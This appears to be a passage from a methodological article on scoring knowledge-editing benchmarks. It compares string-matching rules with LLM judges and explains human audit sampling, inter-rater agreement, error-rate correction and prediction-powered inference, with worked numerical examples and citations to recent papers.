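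The unedited model should score close to zero only on invented facts, since it may already know the answers to specificity questions. The old answer should be marked wrong only if the edit replaces it, not if the edit adds another correct answer.

Shuffling works best within one question type and one editing method, which keeps the length and topic of the answers typical. Some shuffled answers will be correct by chance. If "English" is the gold answer to a fifth of the questions and the model's answer to a fifth of them, about 4% of the shuffled pairs will match because the answer is correct. The team can avoid this by not pairing questions that share a gold answer. The shuffled score probably still understates the rate of accidental matches, because related names tend to appear together. A wrong answer about the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi is more likely to mention Rome than an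 answer about someone else.

For each match, the program should record whether it lies in the question or the answer, how many tokens come before it, and whether it is a whole word. The team can then sort by these fields and start with matches that appear late or inside longer words.

Most of these tests look for undeserved credit. Rewording correct answers tests for the opposite error, credit wrongly denied. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were reworded without changing their meaning. Their official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, while F1 fell only to 77.2%. The test used only 12 pairs of answers, so the 95% interval for the fall in exact match is wide, but its lower end is still 36 points.

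A surprisingly good result should also prompt a check. *Auditing the Audit* reports that a Mistral model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias. The score looked like near-perfect fairness, but the data loader had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice every time.

### Naming and counting the causes

Raters should check each disagreement in two passes, because the matched span helps them find the cause but also reveals that the string rule accepted the answer. In the first pass, they see only the edit, question, gold answers and full output, and decide whether the answer is right. In the second, they also see the span and both scorers' verdicts, and name the cause.

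The most common cause of disagreement may be a simple parsing failure. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two LLM judges relabelled 1,770 results that a strict string rule had already scored. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, disagreed with the string rule on 3.4% of the results, or about 60. On the 1,515 results that the string program could parse, the judge disagreed on 1.8%, or about 27. More than half of the disagreements therefore came from the 255 results that the program could not parse, for example because the model had put its answer in bold. A better parser could remove most of these disagreements without changing the scoring rule.

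*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* classifies 65 answers that containment accepted and strict exact match rejected. In 31, the match was irrelevant text. Another 29 mentioned the gold answer without giving it as the answer, and only 5 were right but wordy. All 5 came from the same experimental condition, so the string rules did not treat the conditions equally. A rule-based program assigned these labels, and a spot check of 10 found no mistakes. This is weak evidence, because a program that mislabelled a quarter of the answers would still pass such a check about 6% of the time.

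A team can also use the counts to choose a remedy. Whole-word matching should remove most of the 31 irrelevant matches but few of the 29 passing mentions. Removing the passing mentions requires an LLM judge or a rule about where the answer must appear.

A team can also identify why judges make mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Korean statutes, compared a judge's verdicts with human ones and examined examples of every combination of verdicts. The judge often accepted generic answers that left out a required name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. It also tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a short reference answer.

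### Why disagreements can't give an accuracy

Suppose a team scores the same 1,000 answers with both scorers. Both accept 500, only the string rule accepts 150, only the judge accepts 100, and both reject 250. The string score is 65% and the judge's score is 60%.

Suppose the team reads all 250 disagreements and finds that 100 of those answers are right. It has learned a lot about how the scorers differ, but it hasn't read the other 750 answers. Strictly, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 10%, if all 750 are wrong, to 85%, if all are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls such limits identification bounds. Unlike a confidence interval, they come from the answers nobody has read, so further study of the disagreements can't narrow them.

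Both scorers can agree and still be wrong, because they use the same gold answers. If a gold answer is out of date, both may accept a wrong answer, and if the list omits a valid answer, both may reject it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on cases decided by written rules, with an answer key built by AI. When people reviewed the key, they reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases. In the cases the researchers inspected, the key usually didn't account for a second clause, often from a newer document. An LLM judge that relied on this key would have made the same mistakes as a string search.

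### The four-cell estimate

To estimate the accuracy, the team samples from all four groups and weights each result by the size of its group. Let *N* be the total number of answers and *N*ᵢ the number in cell *i*. If the team reads *n*ᵢ answers from that cell and finds a share *p*ᵢ correct, the estimate is

accuracy = Σᵢ (*N*ᵢ/*N*) *p*ᵢ

and its standard error is approximately

SE = √( Σᵢ (*N*ᵢ/*N*)² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ )

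The table continues the example, with 40 answers read from each cell. The percentages are rounded for simplicity, since 40 readings can only give multiples of 2.5%.

| Cell | Answers | Read | Found correct | Estimated number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 500 | 40 | 98% | 490 |
| String only | 150 | 40 | 10% | 15 |
| Judge only | 100 | 40 | 85% | 85 |
| Both reject | 250 | 40 | 2% | 5 |
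| Total | 1,000 | 160 | | 595 |

The estimated accuracy is 59.5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 56.5% to 62.5%, which includes the judge's score of 60% but not the string score of 65%.

The judge's score is close to the true score partly because its errors cancel. It accepted about 25 wrong answers (10 that both scorers accepted and 15 that only the judge accepted) and rejected about 20 correct ones. The string rule accepted about 145 wrong answers and rejected about 90 correct ones. These counts give each scorer's error rates, which a team can use to correct scores on other answers of the same kind.

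The weights are necessary because the sample contains far more disagreements than the full set does. Without them, the 160 readings would average 49%. Pohl and colleagues reweighted their 200 rated examples for the same reason. A simple random sample of 160 answers would need no weights, but its standard error would be about 3.9 points, more than twice that of the weighted estimate.

Reading the same number of answers from each cell is a reasonable default. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge is most reliable, but cell size also matters. In the example, the answers that both scorers accept contribute more than half of the variance because that cell is so large. The best division of 160 readings, about 60, 39, 31 and 30 in the order of the table, would reduce the standard error only from 1.53 to 1.47 points.

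To compare two editing methods, the team needs a separate estimate for each, because a scorer's error rates can differ between them. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of their difference is about 2.1 points. A true gap of less than about four points would then be hard to distinguish from chance.

Two published audits use similar designs. In one of them, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had automatic labels for whether each claim in a model's answer was supported by evidence and whether it was relevant. They sampled 300 claims, split evenly among the four label combinations, with at most one claim per response. They warn that agreement on such a balanced sample is not the same as agreement across all claims.

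In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) compared each of 12,726 computer-generated labels for product descriptions with the majority vote of 21 LLM judges (seven models with three prompts each). Experts reviewed all 1,416 disagreements, and an annotator checked 400 of the 11,310 agreements. If every agreement had been right, the original labels would have been 92.6% accurate. But the annotator overturned 12 of the 400, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

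All 12 overturned labels came from the 300 sampled cases in which some judges had dissented, and none came from the 100 unanimous cases. Split votes were overrepresented in the sample, and weighting to correct for this lowered the error rate from 3.0% to 2.37%.

### Raters and their agreement

In the first pass, raters should not know which editing method produced an answer, how either scorer marked it, or which cell it came from. The team should shuffle answers from all the cells together, because a rater who reads 40 accepted answers in a row will soon guess the pattern. Raters also need to know that the edited fact counts as true, and whether they are judging the first answer or the whole output.

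Two people should rate at least part of the sample independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading, because two raters who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if they choose carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If rater 1 calls a share *a* of the answers correct and rater 2 a share *b*, then

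*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same formula can measure agreement between a judge and a person. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the changes a user will ask for. An LLM judge decides whether each prediction matches the real request. To check the judge, the researchers sampled 50 predictions it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and hid its verdicts from the annotator. The judge and annotator agreed on 93 of the 100. Since the judge had accepted half, the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.5, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.86.

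Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose two raters read 40 answers from the cell that both scorers accept, and each marks one answer wrong, but a different one. They agree on 95% of the answers, yet kappa is about −0.03. The team should therefore calculate kappa over the whole sample, not within each cell, and report the raw agreement with it.

Researchers should also calculate kappa before the raters discuss their differences. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) does this in its audit, where two annotators had a kappa of 0.82 on whether the evidence supported an answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between people was 0.801 on 1,994 items. An LLM judge whose kappa with a person is about 0.8 may therefore agree with that person as well as another person would, at least on similar questions.

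Someone then has to settle the remaining disagreements. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers, 50 from each part of the benchmark, and a third annotator settled disputes. The LLM judge agreed with the final labels on 92.67% of the answers.

Many disputes come from ambiguous answers, not careless reading. The team should write rules for these answers, with examples, before the main reading, and allow raters to answer "uncertain". Baser and colleagues never count an answer marked uncertain as correct, which is simple but can make the accuracy look too low. It is better to calculate the result twice, counting the uncertain answers first as correct and then as wrong. In the SynthAVE audit, the annotator was unsure about 6 of the 400 agreements. The error rate in the sample was 3.0% if all six labels were right and 4.5% if all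 six were wrong.

If the team uses its hand-checked answers to improve the judge's prompt, it needs a separate set to test the new prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled answers to adjust a judge's prompt and kept another 108 for testing. With the adjusted prompt, Claude Opus 5 matched the human score exactly on 67.6% of the first set and 70.4% of the second, so there was no sign of overfitting.

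### How many answers to read

A small sample can miss rare errors completely. If a share *r* of the answers in a cell are scored wrongly, the number of readings needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*

That is 59 readings for an error rate of 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. Conversely, if a team finds no errors in *n* readings, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. This gives the 1.5% limit for the 200 error-free answers in *Injecting Falsehoods*.

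Both rules assume a random sample. Ye and colleagues rated the first 100 outputs, which represent the rest only if the order of the data is unrelated to how hard the answers are to judge.

Even a random sample of 100 may contain too few errors to show which way a judge is biased. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), an annotator checked 100 random responses to unanswerable questions and disagreed with the judge on 16. In 10 of these, the judge marked the response as declining to answer and the annotator didn't. The paper describes this as a conservative bias that doesn't favour any model. But 16 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. All 100 responses came from GPT-4o-mini, so the sample can't show whether the judge's bias varies between models.

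Rare errors matter most among the answers that both scorers accept, because this cell is usually large. In the worked example, the team found about one wrong answer in 40 there. With so few errors, the standard error understates the uncertainty, and the true error rate could be as high as 13%. That would mean 65 wrong answers instead of 10, and an overall accuracy of 54%. If the team read 150 answers from this cell and found three wrong, the upper limit would fall to about 6%, or roughly 30 wrong answers.

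## Reporting both scores

A team can learn how far to trust its own scores by checking answers by hand, but readers can judge for themselves only if the team publishes both scores and enough detail to reproduce them. Many papers omit much simpler information. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

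### What to publish

Each item in the table would have exposed or explained a problem in a published evaluation.

| Item | Problem |
|---|---|
| String rule, normalisation and the exact text searched | Joined containment scored 38 to 44 points above the judge on forgetfulness questions in the PropMEND tests |
| Prompt, maximum length and stop rule | ROME's judge score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when Yang and colleagues let the model write past the gold length |
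| Judge model, version, prompt and parser | Two judges with the same task agreed with Pohl and colleagues' raters on 90.3% and 62.5% of zsRE answers |
| Cut-off between right and wrong | One set of judge scores can give an accuracy of 56.7% or 75.8% (explained below) |
| Both scores for each question type | For the unedited PropMEND model, the scores differ by 1.5 points on pooled specificity but by 40.7 on forgetfulness |
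| Both scores for the unedited model | By containment, LoRA was the best of four editors on RippleEdits with GPT-J, but the unedited model did better |
| Both scores for an empty answer | Up to 47.5% of the PropMEND forgetfulness questions gave credit for any answer |
| Four-cell table of agreement | DLLM-Searcher's string and judge averages differed by 0.4 points, possibly because errors cancelled |
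| Raw outputs | Only the full text shows that a model wrote "April 1st" and then changed the date |

The prompt can change which method scores higher. Ikram and colleagues tested their editors with and without a short instruction before each question. On zsRE with the instruction, CrispEdit scored 80.5% and its sequential version scored 71.1%. Without the instruction, CrispEdit scored 57.4% and the sequential version scored 72.8%.

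When a judge marks answers on a scale, the accuracy depends on which marks count as correct. On the 0-to-5 scale that Ye and colleagues use for factuality, 56.7% of answers from a Qwen3.5 model edited with ROME got a 5, and 24.2% got a 0. The accuracy is 56.7% if only a 5 counts as correct, and 75.8% if any mark above 0 does. The paper's headline figure, 65.8, is the average mark converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

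Papers should also state how many gold answers the judge sees per call. Liu and colleagues show their judge one gold answer at a time and count the model's answer as correct if it matches any of them. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of these comparisons and its errors were independent, a wrong answer would pass 23% of the time when there are five gold answers. A judge's errors on the same answer are probably related, so the real increase would be smaller.

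### Why not average the two scores

A single average looks like a fair compromise, but it has a hidden assumption:

average = share both accept + ½ × share only one accepts

Averaging the two scores counts half of the disagreements as right answers, but there is no general reason for half of them to be right. When a question contains a gold answer, for example, almost all the answers that only string matching accepts may be wrong.

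Averaging the two scores can also reverse a comparison. Zhou and colleagues report F1 and judge accuracy for their search agents. DLLM-Searcher, which writes long answers, scored 7.25 on F1 and 36.65 with the judge. A model that answered directly, without searching, scored 21.88 and 23.60. The averages are 21.95 and 22.74, which puts DLLM-Searcher slightly behind even though its judge score is 13 points higher. F1 penalises every extra word, so DLLM-Searcher's low F1 probably reflects length more than accuracy.

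### Which score should lead

Designers should choose a leading score for each question type before they see any results. Containment on the answer alone suits short, closed answers, such as names and dates, if the alias list is good and the model answers briefly. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and lets readers check each match. A judge suits free text, where a string search can miss many right answers, as it did in Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments. The other score should be used as a check, and if the two scores diverge for one method or question type, someone should read the answers.

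Neither score works for a question that contains its own gold answer, so the designers should repair or remove such questions. For the question about a sibling of Prince "which is not Nicholas Carminowe", deleting Carminowe from the gold answers is enough. If the overlap comes from a broad alias, such as "Grammy Award", a more specific alias may fix it. The designers should publish a list of the questions they changed or removed, so that others can rescore older outputs in the same way.

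### Correcting a score for known errors

If people have checked enough answers to estimate a scorer's error rates, a simple formula can correct its score. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. This is not the editing measure called specificity. The earlier formula *S* = α + (1 − α − β)*T* relates an observed score *S* to the true accuracy *T*, with α equal to 1 − specificity and β equal to 1 − sensitivity. Solving it for *T* gives

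true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction works equally well for a string-matching rule.

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, correcting for scorer error changes an observed score of 0.80 to 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125, and 0.60 to 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625. When true accuracy is above 75%, the scorer rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so the correction raises the score. Below 75%, the reverse is true and the correction lowers it. The gap between the two methods therefore grows from 20 points to 25.

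A team that has done the four-cell reading for a method already has an estimate of the method's accuracy on those answers. The formula is more useful for estimating accuracy on other answers from the same method, such as those on a larger test set.

### Why each editing method needs its own error rates

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers can give impossible results when used to correct another model's scores. The judge accepted 1.2% of answers from Ikram and colleagues' unedited Llama 3 model on CounterFact. With a specificity of 0.85, the corrected accuracy would be −17%. The judge's specificity on that model's answers must have been much higher.

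The mistake is harder to notice when comparing two editors. Suppose editor A has an observed score of 0.80 and editor B has 0.76. The judge accepts 95% of A's right answers and rejects 85% of its wrong ones, and the team uses these rates to correct both scores, getting 81.3% for A and 76.3% for B. But if B's model tends to repeat itself, and the judge therefore accepts only 85% of its right answers, B's true accuracy is (0.76 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or 87.1%, which makes B the better editor.

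*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal with real models. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and classified whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

| Estimate | Gemma 3 (%) | Qwen 2.5 (%) | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
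|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 | |
| Judge's score | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, each model's own error rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates made the comparison worse than no correction. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones (65.2% versus 74.6%).

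This judge had a harder task than comparing an answer with a gold answer, so an editing judge will usually do better. But the same calculation applies, and smaller differences in judge quality also cause problems. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and a 95% interval for the difference in judge quality included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

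The uncertainty grows as the scorer gets worse. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing the observed score by *J* also divides its random error by *J*, so the error becomes 1.25 times as large when *J* is 0.8 and 10 times as large when *J* is 0.1.

The error rates are also estimates, so they add uncertainty to the corrected score. An observed score of 0.80 on 1,000 answers has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the team estimated the error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 2.8 points. Here the correction removes a bias of only 1.25 points, so the raw score would typically be closer to the truth. The correction helps more at a score of 0.60, where the bias is 3.75 points.

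In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy is zero, so part of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and number of labels, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide for an observed score of 0.70.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

If people have to label answers anyway, the team could report the accuracy calculated from those labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. For all seven, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the error-rate correction with the same number of labels.

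Prediction-powered inference uses the same data more efficiently than the error-rate correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. For one editing method, prediction-powered inference works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of *m* answers and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on the sample and on the other *n* answers.
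3. On the sample, subtract the human score from the judge's score to estimate the judge's bias.
4. Subtract this bias from the judge's score on the other answers.

As a formula,

estimate = judge on the rest − (judge on the sample − people on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers that no person has graded. On another 200 answers, graded by both the judge and people, the judge accepts 61% and people accept 57%. The judge's bias is therefore about 4 percentage points, and subtracting it from 60% gives an estimate that people would accept 56% of the 1,000 answers.

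A refined version, called PPI++, adds a weight λ that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = people on the sample + λ × (judge on the rest − judge on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value for a single score is

λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × Cov(*y*, *ŷ*)/Var(*ŷ*)

where *y* is the human label and *ŷ* is the judge's verdict, both 0 or 1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 200 sample answers and wrongly rejected 6. Then λ is about 0.67, and the estimate is 57 + 0.67 × (60 − 61), or 56.3%.

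| Estimate | Result (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0 | 1.5, ignoring bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 57.0 | 3.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 55.7 | 3.3 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 56.0 | 2.7 |
| PPI++ | 56.3 | 2.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. In the example, 200 human labels with PPI++ have an effective sample size of about 420.

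*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) combines human labels with any automatic metric, not only an LLM's score, and for a fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased even if the metric is biased. A team can therefore calculate the effective sample size for both containment and the judge, and see which one saves more human labeling on each question type.

Some benchmarks need an extra step because people label individual answers but the benchmark scores them in groups. MQuAKE, for example, counts an item as correct if the model correctly answers any of three wordings of a question. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to a similar mismatch in search, where people label documents but the metric scores queries.

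The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same editing method's output. If the team labelled extra disagreements, as in the four-cell design, it has to weight the labelled answers first. Lee and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the labelled answers and the rest differ in accuracy, whereas the error-rate correction stays valid if the judge's error rates are the same in both. In practice, labels from one editing method therefore can't be used for another.

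PPI++ doesn't fully solve the problem of a poor judge either. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which fell outside its interval (5.9 to 23.7).

Arawjo recommends the method only when the squared correlation between judge and human labels is at least 0.4 (it is about 0.63 in the example). His software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. He also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations, many numerical measures of agreement showed the highest risk of a false positive near "almost perfect" agreement. One likely reason is that a less noisy judge makes even a small, consistent bias look statistically significant. The correlation of 0.884 between Ye and colleagues' judge and their human raters therefore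 wouldn't justify using such a test to compare two editors.

### What recent editing papers disclose

Three recent papers show how much practice varies.

| | Liu and colleagues (PropMEND) | Ye and colleagues | Ikram and colleagues (CrispEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading score for free text | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Judge, GPT-4o-mini |
| Other score | Joined containment, in the appendix | Comparison of two probabilities | Teacher-forced score, in the appendix |
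| Do both scores cover the same written answers? | Yes | No | No |
| Unedited model included? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues come closest to reporting everything on the list above. They state the string rule exactly, including that it searches the question, and they give the 20-token limit and both scores for each question type. From these details, a reader can work out a limit on how many questions gave automatic credit, but not how often the two scorers disagreed on individual answers, because the scores are averages.

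Ye and colleagues disclose more about the judge, including the whole rubric and how well the judge agrees with human raters, but they do not report a string score for the same chat answers. They argue that edited models reason better in a chat than older tests suggest, but their chat test changes the prompt, the form of the answer and the scorer together. Checking whether each chat answer contains the expected string would help to separate the effect of the scorer from the effects of the other two changes.

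Ikram and colleagues include teacher-forced scores "for completeness" but don't expect them to reflect real use. Those scores allow comparison with older papers. A containment score for the generated answers would add a check on the LLM judge.

### What it costs

Ikram and colleagues say earlier papers used teacher forcing because of computing cost. Their main table covers 13 systems and three datasets, with 3,000 edits each. If each edit has one direct question and one paraphrase, and the model answers both with and without the instruction, the judge must give 468,000 verdicts. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per verdict and $0.20 per million tokens, the judge would cost about $94. A stronger judge could cost many times more. Generating the answers costs extra, but containment can then score the same answers at almost no additional cost.

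Human labelling takes far more time. Labelling 200 answers for each of the 13 systems on each of the three datasets would mean reading 7,800 answers, or 130 hours of work at one minute each. A team can reduce this by labelling answers only from the methods whose ranking matters and making weaker claims about the others.

Judge models also change, and providers withdraw old ones. A team that has saved its raw outputs can run a new judge on them and publish both judges' scores. Fiedler points out that the human labels remain usable too, as long as the team runs the new judge on the labelled answers and estimates that judge's error rates.

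Changing the leading score makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and no fixed formula can convert between them because the gap between scorers varies by method. The benchmark's original score should therefore stay in an appendix, under a name that states the rule, such as "containment in question and answer" instead of "exact match". If the benchmark's designers repair or remove questions, they should score the unedited model and at least one widely used editor on both the old and new versions, so that readers can see how much of the change in scores comes from the changed questions.
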